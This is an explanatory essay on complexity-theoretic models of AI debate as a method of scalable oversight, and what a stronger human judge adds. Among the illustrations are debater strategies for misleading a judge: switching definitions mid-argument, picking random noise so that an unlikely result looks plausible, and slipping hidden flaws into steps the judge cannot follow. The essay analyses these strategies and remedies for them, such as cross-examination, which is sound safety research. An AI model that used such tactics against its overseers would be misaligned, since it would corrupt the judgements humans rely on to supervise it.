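# What complexity-theoretic models of AI debate imply about the value of a stronger judge

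## Debate, complexity classes and four ways a judge can be stronger

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check unaided. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it because, in training on human feedback, people can reward good behaviour only when they recognise it, and on some tasks they will not. The proposed game has five steps.

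1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may agree.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater plays only to win.

After training, the developers can stop at step 2 and take the answer, since the debates have already done their work on the debaters.

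Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not a full comparison of beaches and weather, but it can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments if each side picked its best reply at every point.

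The theory relies heavily on optimal play, mostly assuming that each debater uses the best strategy that exists, however much computation it takes. Irving and colleagues also rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and that real systems may not meet these conditions.

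If the debaters are as good as the theory requires, a more capable judge might let debate settle more questions, or might add little once the judge can check a single step. Irving and colleagues lean towards the second view. They argue that beyond some threshold of judge performance, only the capacity of the debaters limits debate in practice, and they leave open whether humans are above that threshold. In case humans are not, they suggest majority votes among several judges, more weight for the better ones, different instructions, and practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" as one of four ingredients of a training signal that rewards what the developers want. It is harder to say how good that input has to be. Complexity theory gives one way to study this, by modelling the judge as an algorithm with stated limits.

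### Six complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no problems solvable within a stated limit on time, memory or proof checking. The limit grows with $n$, the length of the question in bits. Polynomial growth stays below a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$, while exponential growth looks like $2^n$. At $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Example: can a passenger get from one town to another with at most three changes of train?
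- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Example: can 200 wedding guests sit at 20 tables so that no two who have quarrelled share one? Finding a plan may be very hard, but anyone can check a plan once they have it.
- The polynomial hierarchy extends NP by allowing a fixed number of alternating choices before the check. Example: can a jeweller with a small safe lock away some pieces so that no thief, whatever he takes from the rest, can fit more than £10,000 worth into one bag?
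- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Example: does the first player win a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns, on a board of any size, if both sides play perfectly?
- EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. Example: does White win from a given position in chess on a board of any size, with no rule that cuts long games short?
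- NEXP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Example: the wedding again, except that every possible 100-letter name is a guest and a short rule determines who has quarrelled with whom. Here even the seating plan is too long to write down.

Each class contains the ones above it in the list, but mathematicians know whether it contains anything more in only a few cases. They have proved that P differs from EXP. The proof, which goes back to Hartmanis and Stearns in the 1960s, uses a program D that takes the text of any other program, runs that program on its own text for an exponential number of steps, and returns the opposite answer. D needs only exponential time. Suppose a polynomial-time program always gave the same answers as D. Run on its own text (padded with blanks if the text is too short),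 it would finish within D's step limit, so D would return the opposite answer. Therefore no such program exists.

The best-known result about debate is that a polynomial-time judge of optimal debaters can decide everything in PSPACE. This is a gain over the unaided judge only if PSPACE is larger than P, which nearly everyone in the field believes but nobody has proved. PSPACE lies between P and EXP, which are known to differ, so it must differ from at least one of them, but nobody knows which. In the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a post that ranks debate and rival training methods by the class each can reach, a reader stated explicitly the assumption that P differs from PSPACE.

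Another commenter there pointed out a difficulty with the whole approach, which is that complexity classes describe how the resources a problem requires grow with its size, while people have fixed resources. A person can solve any small logic puzzle of a type that is NP-hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that task is in P. The same difficulty applies to judge strength. A judge who thinks a thousand times faster is still, by definition, a polynomial-time judge, so a model that represents judges only by their complexity class treats the fast judge and the slow one the same. A stronger judge can therefore add nothing in the model but save a real person years of work. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as only analogies.

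### "Exists" and "for all" as moves in a game

Two logical phrases, "there exists" and "for all", connect debate to these classes. Let $H$ be the judge, a polynomial-time algorithm that outputs true or false. A problem in NP has the form "there exists an $x$ such that $H(q,x)$ is true", or $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, where $q$ is the question and $x$ the proof. Such a problem needs only one player, Alice, who supplies $x$ for the judge to check.

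The jeweller's problem has the form $\exists x\,\forall y\, H(q,x,y)$: there exists a choice of pieces to lock away such that for all choices the thief makes, the loot stays under the limit. In a debate, "exists" becomes a move by Alice and "for all" becomes a move by Bob. Alice names the pieces to lock away, Bob packs the bag, and the judge weighs it and adds up the prices. If a safe choice exists, Alice makes it and nothing Bob packs can beat her, but if there is none, Bob can beat whatever she names. With best play on both sides, the winner of one short game therefore shows whether a statement about an enormous number of possible games is true.

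Longer debates can settle harder problems. A debate with a fixed number of moves reaches the corresponding level of the polynomial hierarchy, and a debate whose length grows polynomially with the length of the question reaches PSPACE. In Go, for example, a novice cannot tell whether an expert's opening move was good, because that depends on all the ways the game might continue. But the novice can watch the expert play a second expert to the end, check that both followed the rules, and count the score. The score shows who won that game, but it shows whether the opening move was good only if both experts played perfectly.

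The judge $H$ performs a polynomial-time check whether the debate has one move or thousands. Only the number of moves before that check changes, which is the main reason to suspect that debate's power comes mostly from its rules.

### Four kinds of strength, and a disputed software change

"Stronger" can mean several things, however, and a software dispute is a good example for telling them apart. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code. Alice wrote the change and Bob reviews it. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step on that input to show that it returns the right one. Bob disputes one step of the trace, a call to an external library, saying that the library does not behave as Alice supposes.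 Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob answers that the production system runs a different version. The judge can now decide the debate by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

The judge's *computing power* is how hard a calculation it can do on what it has read. A judge with a computer might run the disputed function on the disputed input, and then the debaters would not need to argue about the library. A judge that could calculate whether the function is right on every possible input would be much stronger. That is a "for all" question, and no known polynomial-time algorithm can settle such questions in general.

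The *reading budget* is the number of bits the judge reads, or human judgements it uses, in one debate. In the example the judge reads a version number, but another judge might be willing to read the whole trace or all ten thousand lines of the change. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) formalises this as Debate Query Complexity, the smallest number of bits of the debate's transcript that a verifier must inspect to decide a given yes-or-no function correctly. A judge with more computing power does not automatically have a larger reading budget. For example, a supercomputer might be allowed to read only twenty bits.

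*Step size* is the largest claim the judge can settle without further argument. A newcomer can settle which version of the library is running. An experienced engineer might settle, from a glance at the trace, whether the function does what the customer intended, and the debate could stop three exchanges earlier. Small steps make more work largely for the debaters, who have to break their argument down until the judge can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to earlier work on efficient debate, warns that this could be a lot of work, because an AI system may reach a conclusion in far fewer steps than a person would need to check it. If the system takes a million steps, and the version that people can check takes the square of that, someone has to produce a trillion steps.

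*Step accuracy* is how reliably the judge settles a single claim of that size. If the judge mistakenly opens the test system's configuration file and reads the version number there, the wrong debater wins, and no later stage can correct the error because the judge's check is the last one. In practice, people make more mistakes on larger claims, so accuracy falls as step size grows. Using more of the reading budget can sometimes improve accuracy, for example by asking three engineers instead of one, though this helps little if all three share the same misconception.

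These four names are not standard in the literature. Distinguishing the four kinds of strength matters because a theorem about one may imply nothing about the others.

### The judge's procedure and human judgement

In the 2018 model, the judge is a single algorithm, $H$. Later work splits the judge into a verifier and an oracle, a distinction needed to understand most of the theorems since. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models a debate as two debaters, $A$ and $B$, and a verifier, $V$, all with access to an oracle, $\mathcal{O}$.

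$V$ is a short, mechanical procedure that a computer could run. It determines which parts of the debate to read, which question to put to a person, and how to turn the reply into a verdict. The judgement oracle $\mathcal{O}$ stands for the person. It is a function that takes a question and returns yes or no in a single step, and nobody can look inside it. In the software example, $V$ is the rule "go to the step Bob pointed at, ask whether it is right, and let Alice win if the reply is yes", and $\mathcal{O}$ is the engineer who replies. The oracle can also stand for search results, sensor readings or any other opaque source of answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same set-up, with the goal of solving as broad a class of problems as possible with few queries to $\mathcal{O}$.

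The debaters may also consult $\mathcal{O}$, although no AI system has a person available at every step of its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that these queries represent the debater's own predictions of what a person would reply, based on what it learned in training. Only the queries from $V$ reach a real person and take up that person's time, so a debate can involve a million predicted human judgements and only one actual judgement.

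Of the four kinds of strength, computing power and reading budget are limits on $V$, while step size and step accuracy are properties of $\mathcal{O}$. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* expresses step size in its notation by letting the oracle return "I don't know", which an oracle with a larger step size does less often. Step accuracy is harder to express, for a reason discussed below.

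What it means for a protocol to work has an exact definition in this setting. Let $L$ be the set of questions whose correct answer is yes. Alice claims that the answer to question $x$ is yes, and Bob denies it. The 2023 definition fixes one honest strategy for each of them and two numbers, $c > \tfrac12 > s$, and requires two things:

- Completeness: if $x \in L$, honest Alice wins with probability at least $c$ against every possible Bob.
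- Soundness: if $x \notin L$, Alice wins with probability at most $s$ against honest Bob, whatever strategy she uses.

Completeness means that a true claim can be defended successfully, and soundness means that a false claim can be defeated. A protocol needs both, since a judge who always sides with Alice has perfect completeness and no soundness. "Every possible" includes opponents with unlimited computing time, so the honest side must be able to win using far less computation than the liar. This formalizes the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. When the oracle's replies are fixed and nobody uses randomness, $c$ is 1 and $s$ is 0. When replies vary, as human replies do, the gap may be as small as $\tfrac35$ against $\tfrac25$, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens it. The definition also limits the running time of the honest debaters, the running time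 of $V$, and the number $q$ of questions that $V$ may ask $\mathcal{O}$.

### Relativising

A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party has the same black-box oracle, whatever that oracle replies. Many famous theorems don't relativise, because their proofs need the code of the computation. These proofs rewrite the code as algebra and then check the algebra at points that don't correspond to any yes-or-no question. This works for a program but not for a person, because an engineer can say whether a step in a trace is right, but can't answer a version of the question in which "right" and "wrong" have become numbers in some large arithmetic system.

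Chen and colleagues report the view of UK AISI's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This rule of thumb has exceptions, such as checking a piece of mathematics that involves no human judgement. But when a person makes the final judgement, a proof that needs that person's source code is no use. The 2018 debate result relativises, whereas the corresponding theorem for a single AI system arguing before the judge does not, which is the theoretical reason for having two debaters.

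These papers do not spell out what relativising implies for judge strength, but it follows from the words "whatever that oracle replies". A theorem that holds for every oracle holds for both the novice's judgement and the expert's. The same procedure $V$ works with either, but its answer can differ. In these models, the correct answer is by definition the one that a full computation would reach if it could consult $\mathcal{O}$ at every step. Each oracle therefore sets its own standard of correctness and cannot be wrong by it, which makes accuracy hard to express. If the engineer believes that a certain kind of timing bug is harmless, a sound debate will find in Alice's favour on a change that contains one, without violating the theorem.

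## A polynomial-time judge and optimal debaters: the 2018 model

The 2018 model of Irving and colleagues is simpler than the later ones because it has no oracle, only the judge $H$. The judge never makes a mistake and the debaters can compute anything, so the main thing left to vary about the judge is its computing power. This makes the model well suited to studying what a more powerful judge adds, which depends on how many messages the debaters may send.

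### From no messages to polynomially many

Irving and colleagues order debates by the number of messages the judge reads before deciding. $\Sigma_n\mathrm{P}$ is the $n$-th level of the polynomial hierarchy.

| Messages | What the debate settles | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H(q)$ | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP $= \Sigma_1\mathrm{P}$ | reinforcement learning |
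| 2 | $\exists x\,\forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ | two-round games |
| $n$ (fixed) | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,\ldots,x_{n-1})$ | $\Sigma_n\mathrm{P}$ | $n$-round games |
| polynomially many | the same, with $n$ growing with the question | PSPACE | games of variable length |

With no messages, the judge answers the question alone. This corresponds to supervised learning, which trains a model to copy people's answers. The model can average out people's random errors but otherwise does no better than they do. With one message, the model proposes something and the judge accepts or rejects it. For example, a person who can't steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still tell whether it did one. With two messages, a second system can point out a flaw the person would have missed. The alleged flaw may itself be hard to judge, so the first system may need a third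 message to point out what is wrong with it, and so on.

### Theorem 1 and its ancestry

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper concerns the last row. For any problem $L$ in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many messages solves $L$. The proof uses a textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of alternating choices followed by a polynomial-time check, $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,\ldots)$. The debaters make these choices in turn, and $H$ is the judge.

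The 2018 result follows almost entirely from a textbook theorem that is much older than AI debate. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) describes an imaginary computer that can branch into several continuations at each step. At an "exists" step the computer accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at a "for all" step it accepts only if every branch does. The paper proves that such a machine solves in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves with polynomial memory. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005), a retrospective on Stockmeyer's work, restates this as a game in which two players take turns writing down bits, and a polynomial-time judge looks at the bits and determines the winner. Irving and colleagues (2018) made the players AI systems trained against each other, and the judge a person.

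The 1981 proof shows how little the judge has to do. If a program uses $s$ bits of memory, counting everything it needs to continue, including its place in the code, its memory can have at most $2^s$ different contents. A program that hasn't finished after $2^s$ steps has therefore repeated an earlier state and will never finish. Suppose that the program's memory stops changing once it has an answer, and that it always ends with the same contents if the answer is yes. Then the program answers yes exactly when its memory has these "yes" contents after $2^s$ steps. Alice claims that it does, and the debate runs as follows.

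1. Alice writes down the memory contents at the halfway point, after $2^{s-1}$ steps.
2. Bob picks the half he disputes, either from the start to the halfway point or from there to the end.
3. They do the same with that half, then with half of that, until a single step is left.
4. The judge runs the program for that one step and checks whether the result matches what Alice wrote.

If Alice's claim is true, she writes down the true contents at the halfway point every time, so both halves are true and Bob has no false half to pick. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever she writes, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a false half each time, and the debate ends with a false single step, which the judge catches.

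With 1,000 bits of memory, the program might run for $2^{1000}$ steps, about $10^{301}$. The debate takes 1,000 exchanges, and Alice's messages total a million bits, roughly 20,000 words of plain text. The judge runs the program for one step. Irving and colleagues note that debate still reaches PSPACE if the judge can follow only a few consecutive statements at a time.

The same construction explains why debate stops at PSPACE. Alice has to fit the program's memory contents at the halfway point into a message, but a program that runs for exponential time can fill an exponential amount of memory, which is too much to write down.

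### Counting the primes below 64

Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. There are 18 primes below 64, but suppose Alice claims there are 19. At each move she must say how many primes lie in each half of the disputed range, and Bob says which count is false.

| Disputed range | Alice's claim | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 32–63 |
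| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 49 |

At each move the judge checks only that the two counts add up to the claim, such as $11 + 8 = 19$. At the end, Alice claims that 49 is prime. The judge divides 49 by 2, 3, 5 and 7, finds that $7 \times 7 = 49$, and awards the win to Bob. It has done six additions and tested one number instead of all 64.

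Alice had to put the extra prime somewhere, and Bob could have followed it wherever she put it. If she had said 18 at the start, she could have given true counts at every step, and Bob would have had no winning reply.

If Bob had disputed the range 0–31 on his first move, Alice would have won, because her count of 11 for that range was correct, and the false total would have stood. Bob therefore needs to know the true count for each half from the first move on, although the judge never needs to know any of them.

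The work that debate saves the judge grows quickly with the range. There are about $10^{30}$ numbers to test below $2^{100}$. The fastest known algorithm for the exact count takes on the order of $2^{n/2}$ steps for a range of $2^n$, or about $10^{15}$ steps here. In the debate, the judge does 100 additions and tests one number.

Suppose a stronger judge can count the primes in a block of 16 numbers by itself. The debate about 64 could then stop after the second exchange, when Alice claims four primes between 48 and 63 and the judge finds three. In general, a judge that can test $2^k$ numbers saves $k$ exchanges. Irving and colleagues do not calculate this, but it follows from the halving. A judge about a thousand times faster ($2^{10}$) shortens the debate about $2^{100}$ from 100 exchanges to 90. The judge also does more work, because it tests 1,024 numbers to avoid ten additions. Bob doesn't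 gain much either, because he still has to know which half of $2^{100}$ numbers Alice has miscounted.

### Changing only the judge

The thousandfold speed-up leaves the judge within polynomial time. The table below shows the effect of replacing $H$ with a judge from a higher complexity class while keeping the debaters optimal and the messages polynomially long. The first row is the 2018 model. The other rows are standard derivations that are not in the 2018 paper.

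| Judge | Alone | Debate of $n$ messages | Polynomially many messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| polynomial time | P | $\Sigma_n\mathrm{P}$ | PSPACE |
| polynomial time, with free answers to any question at level $k$ | level $k$ and slightly more | $\Sigma_{n+k}\mathrm{P}$ | PSPACE |
| polynomial memory | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| exponential time | EXP | EXP | EXP |

If the judge is a PSPACE machine, an algorithm with polynomial memory can work out who wins under optimal play by going through every possible debate, one at a time. Alice is winning on her turn if at least one of her possible messages leads to her winning, and on Bob's turn only if all of his do. There are exponentially many debates, but the algorithm only needs to remember the current one and some notes on which branches it has finished. At the end of each debate, it runs the judge, records the verdict and erases the rest. Since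 the judge needs only polynomial memory, so does the whole search.

Debate with a PSPACE judge therefore can't settle anything outside PSPACE, which is no more than it can settle with a polynomial-time judge. A PSPACE judge also doesn't need debaters, since it could do the whole search alone.

With an EXP judge, the same search works, but the limit is on time instead of memory. There are exponentially many debates and the judge spends exponential time on each, so the total time is still exponential, and debate can settle only problems in EXP. It can settle all of them, because the judge can ignore the debaters and solve the problem itself. EXP is believed to be larger than PSPACE, so the stronger judge probably does let debate settle more problems, but only ones the judge could solve alone.

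The debaters contribute something as well only if the debate is allowed to grow. Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating machines with exponential time solve exactly the problems in EXPSPACE, those that an ordinary computer can solve with exponential memory. An EXP judge that reads exponentially long debates would therefore reach EXPSPACE, though part of that gain comes from the additional reading.

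Longer debates help even a judge with little memory. Chandra and colleagues also proved that alternating machines with polynomial memory and no time limit can solve every problem in EXP. Alice can't write down an exponentially large memory, so in their construction she and Bob argue about one cell at a time. A cell's contents at a given step depend on only four cells at the step before. Alice states the contents of those four, Bob picks the cell he thinks she got wrong, and they repeat the process for that cell. Each message is short, and the judge has to remember only the disputed cell, but the debate may go back through exponentially many steps.

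Other training methods can go further than debate with the same judge. One is amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by putting sub-questions to a model. (HCH is an idealised version, in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can do the same.) The post that ranked training methods by complexity class proved only that amplification reaches PSPACE with a polynomial-time human. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, argues that it reaches EXP with the same human, and still lists debate at PSPACE. Irving and colleagues had expected the two methods to be similar in power. If the newer proof is right, switching from debate to amplification raises the class from PSPACE to EXP, while giving debate a PSPACE judge leaves it at PSPACE.

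### When the debate has a fixed length

In practice, people might read four or ten messages, not polynomially many. With a limit like that, a more powerful judge helps, and the model shows how many messages a given increase in the judge's power can replace.

In Fortnow's account, Meyer and Stockmeyer defined the polynomial hierarchy so that level $k+1$ contains the problems NP would contain if the algorithm checking the proof could get immediate, correct answers to any question at level $k$. A debate with one message from Alice and a judge who has such answers can therefore settle the problems at level $k+1$, and each further message adds another level. So $n$ messages before this judge settle exactly what $n+k$ messages settle before an ordinary polynomial-time judge.

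The jeweller's problem, for example, takes two messages: Alice names the pieces for the safe, and Bob packs the thief's bag. Suppose the judge can solve any problem in NP by itself. Once Alice has named the pieces, the judge can work out whether the thief's bag could hold more than £10,000 worth of the rest, so Bob doesn't need to send a message.

A stronger judge helps only if it has the right ability, however. Suppose that Alice speaks last. A judge that is good only at finding further evidence for her side adds nothing, because an optimal Alice would already have put that evidence in her message. In terms of quantifiers, "there exists an $x$ such that there exists a $y$" is a single choice of the pair $(x, y)$. The judge does help if it can find the rebuttal that Bob has no turn left to make.

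One additional message does as much as giving the judge the ability to solve every NP problem immediately, which includes timetabling, packing, and finding any mathematical proof of reasonable length. Letting the debaters speak once more would be far easier. This conclusion assumes that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ and that the debaters use the extra message optimally. If P equals NP, then every level equals P, as Meyer and Stockmeyer proved, and neither the extra message nor the stronger judge adds anything.

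The exchange rate also explains why the PSPACE column of the table is the same in the first three rows. If the debate can already have polynomially many messages, $k$ more make no difference.

When a question needs more messages than the limit allows, Irving and colleagues would like the debate to end in an admission of ignorance. Their example is a 100-move debate about who wins a longer game. Alice can claim that 100 moves will not settle the matter. The two then play, and Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to hold out. Bob refutes her claim if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, she has justified it. For this to work, the judge must reward justified ignorance, but not so much that the debaters always claim it. A judge who could evaluate the position after move 100 would be able to give an answer in some of these cases.

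### One human for every problem

Theorem 1 allows a different judge for each problem. The judge for prime counting can test whether a number is prime, and the judge for Go knows the rules of Go. A human judge brings the same knowledge and habits to every problem, so one might object that the theorem implies nothing about what debate can do with any particular judge.

The formal answer to the objection is that one judge is enough for all of PSPACE if the question includes the program that would answer it. The judge then only needs to run one step of any program on given memory contents, because the halving debate narrows the dispute to a single step. Fortnow's version of the game also has "a fixed polynomial-time computable judge", and even then, finding out who wins is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

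But this answer moves the difficulty to translating the question into a correct program. That is easy for prime counting, but nobody has a program for "is this treatment plan good for the patient?" If someone proposed one, judging whether it captured what the patient needed would be at least as hard as judging the plan. The models that add an oracle for human judgement are a response to this difficulty, since they let a program query a person's judgement.

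The universal judge also helps make concrete the suggestion by Irving and colleagues that, beyond some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' capacity matters. In this model the threshold is extremely low, since a judge that can run one step of a program has passed it. In a sufficiently long debate, the judge would need more than PSPACE computing power to settle more questions.

Whether people pass the corresponding threshold for ordinary arguments is a separate question. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge knows hardly any of the words, so the debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference. For example, both accept that a certain object is the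 left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the object is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that she is wrong. She can't then deny one of the other statements, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is.

Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy. They ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand, or whether a debater could sneak in a statement with a hidden flaw, and they regard this as a question for experiments. The model assumes that $H$ is reliable on one small step, and more computing power would not give a person that reliability.

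Debaters can also exploit the halving debate without the judge making any mistake. Suppose the dispute is about a simulation with random noise, such as a weather forecast. Alice can choose the noise so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, like a coin coming up heads a thousand times in a row. Bob has no false step to point to, and the judge correctly finds the step it examines plausible. A more expert judge would also find it plausible, so being better at judging single steps doesn't help. In theory, including the random numbers in the question solves the problem by making the simulation deterministic. But Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play that version, especially for chaotic processes.

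### If the debaters are not optimal

Irving and colleagues do not expect any practical learning algorithm to achieve all of PSPACE. They conclude only that, in principle, the capacity of the models and the ability to train them can be the only limits, rather than the judge's feedback. This leaves open what debate can do when play is not optimal.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger points out that debate reaches only NP without the assumption of optimal play. One reader couldn't find this claim in the 2018 paper and concluded that it must refer to a judge checking a proof directly, and Hubinger agreed. The abstract of the 2018 paper has a similar line, that direct judging answers only NP questions.

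If Bob loses, either Alice was right or Bob missed his best reply, and a judge who can't assume optimal play doesn't know which. Only an argument that holds up whatever Bob might have said can convince this judge. Such an argument is a proof the judge can check, and the problems in which every "yes" has such a proof are the problems in NP. The judge still has to rely on Alice to some extent. If she fails to produce a proof, the judge can conclude that the answer is no only if she would have found one had it existed.

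Commenters on the post disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that nobody can build optimal debaters, because they would solve problems outside P and no machine we could build can do that. The arguments for the safety of debate are about optimal debaters, so they would not apply to any system that anyone could build. Another replied that the complexity classes are an analogy, and that P stands for what the human judge can do unaided, which machines can certainly exceed. This commenter also compared the theorem to a convergence proof for a learning algorithm, which doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will work under real conditions but gives one more confidence in it by showing that it works under ideal ones. Hubinger agreed that arguments about optimal play don't automatically carry over to real models, but he didn't think this was necessarily bad news for debate. In his view,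 it means that developers need some guarantees that hold away from the optimum.

The commenter is right if we take the complexity classes literally, since no physical system will play perfectly in debates about arbitrary PSPACE problems. But it would be enough for the debaters to play well on the questions people actually ask, and the theorem gives no evidence either way on whether they would.

A stronger judge, however, helps much more when the debaters are unreliable than when they are optimal. Suppose the judge can trust only a proof it has checked itself. A polynomial-time judge then settles NP. If it also gets free answers to problems at level $k$ of the polynomial hierarchy, it settles level $k+1$, by Meyer and Stockmeyer's definition. A PSPACE judge settles PSPACE, and an EXP judge settles EXP. The class of problems settled therefore rises with the judge's power, whereas with optimal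 debaters and long debates the first three judges all settle the same problems. These are again standard derivations, not claims by Irving and colleagues. They imply that a developer who doubts the debaters has more reason to invest in the judge.

Real debaters will fall between these two extremes, a range Theorem 1 does not cover. Irving and colleagues hope that near the optimum both debaters will still try to be honest, sometimes missing an argument but not deliberately misleading the judge. They suggest that theorists could extend the model to approximately optimal play by introducing randomness. They expect behaviour near the optimum to depend critically on the human judge and the judge's instructions.

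## Cross-examination: harder questions with the same judge, and a judge who reads about twenty bits

In the 2018 model, debate solves only problems in PSPACE because messages are too short to contain an exponentially large memory. Alice can only describe such a memory, and if her description is vague, she can change what she means during the debate.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first half, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each list is right on some reading of "between", and she chooses the reading after Bob has chosen which half to dispute. Bob could prevent this by asking her to define "between" first. But a short description of an exponentially large memory leaves exponentially many readings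 open, and Bob can't ask about all of them before the debate ends.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano proposed a remedy called cross-examination, after their team had seen human debaters exploit this kind of ambiguity in arguments about physics puzzles. It lets Bob question a separate copy of Alice that has heard nothing since she made her claim. The copy has to say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5 without knowing which half Bob will dispute. If it says no, the count of two is false. If it says yes, and also includes 5 in the first half, both counts are right but 5 is counted twice, so Bob disputes the addition. If Alice later switches to another definition, Bob shows the judge the copy's answer.

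This is easy to arrange with AI systems, since developers can restart a model from a saved state. For people, the proposal was to give each debater a partner outside the room, who later answers the same question without having heard the dispute.

### A seating plan nobody can write down

The wedding with every possible 100-letter name on the guest list shows what cross-examination adds. It has about $3 \times 10^{141}$ guests, and a short rule determines who has quarrelled with whom. Alice claims that 20 tables are enough to keep quarrelling guests apart.

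1. Bob names two guests.
2. The judge applies the short rule to check that the two have quarrelled.
3. The judge asks one copy of Alice where the first guest sits, and another copy where the second guest sits. Neither copy hears the other guest's name.
4. If both copies name the same table, Bob wins. Otherwise, Alice wins.

If a single Alice heard both names, she could always put the two guests at different tables. A copy that hears only one name must choose a table from that name alone. Because the copies are identical, their answers define one complete seating plan, though nobody writes it down. If a good plan exists, Alice answers from it and Bob has no winning pair. If none exists, every plan seats some quarrelling pair together, and an optimal Bob names a pair that Alice's plan seats together. In either case, the judge reads 200 letters and two table numbers.

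By a standard theorem about colouring graphs, a polynomial-time algorithm can rewrite any problem in NEXP as a wedding like the one above, with names whose length grows polynomially with the length of the question. A polynomial-time judge with cross-examination can therefore decide every problem in NEXP.

Unlike the gain from ordinary debate, the gain from cross-examination does not depend on an unproved assumption, because NEXP contains EXP, which is provably larger than P. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that cross-examination also settles more questions than ordinary debate.

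The judge still can't verify the seating plan. The judge has seen one pair of guests at different tables, and has to trust that Bob would have named a better pair if there were one. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger makes the same distinction for all the training methods he ranks. He counts a method as reaching a class if optimal play always gives the right answer, whether or not a person could confirm it.

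Bob therefore has to know Alice's plan, which is a strong requirement. Barnes and Christiano assume that he does, because the two debaters are copies of one model and know the same things. But two copies that argue opposite sides may work on different things, and then Bob would not know where Alice seats everyone. Barnes and Christiano also suspect that the game has no stable solution, because a debater gains by being predictable to its own copies and unpredictable to its opponent.

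### Exponential time adds nothing to this judge

Suppose that a deterministic exponential-time judge replaces the polynomial-time judge, only Alice has to answer through copies, and Bob's messages are still polynomially long. Bob then has exponentially many possible messages. After each one, the judge has time to read at most exponentially many of Alice's answers, so the total number of answers it could read across all of Bob's possible messages is still exponential.

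An exponentially long proof can therefore list every answer that could matter. An exponential-time algorithm can check the proof by running the judge against each of Bob's messages. Any problem this judge settles is thus in NEXP, which the polynomial-time judge could already settle. Barnes and Christiano do not derive this, but it follows from the definition of NEXP.

Informally, this is because the judge no longer has to do its own calculations. Alice can keep a record of the enormous calculation an exponential-time judge would run, just as she keeps the seating plan, and Bob can point to the first wrong step. The weaker judge checks that step and reaches the same verdict. This is impossible in ordinary debate, because a record of exponential length doesn't fit into polynomially many messages.

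If Bob could send exponentially long messages, the stronger judge could question Alice about places in a record of doubly exponential length, and the class would grow by another exponential. This gain, too, requires both longer messages and a stronger judge.

Another change of rules lets the polynomial-time judge settle even harder questions. Bob also has to answer through copies, after Alice has fixed her record, and Alice then points to one error in his record. By the same kind of argument, the judge can now settle questions at the second level of an exponential-time version of the polynomial hierarchy, whose first level is NEXP.

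### When neither debater hears the other

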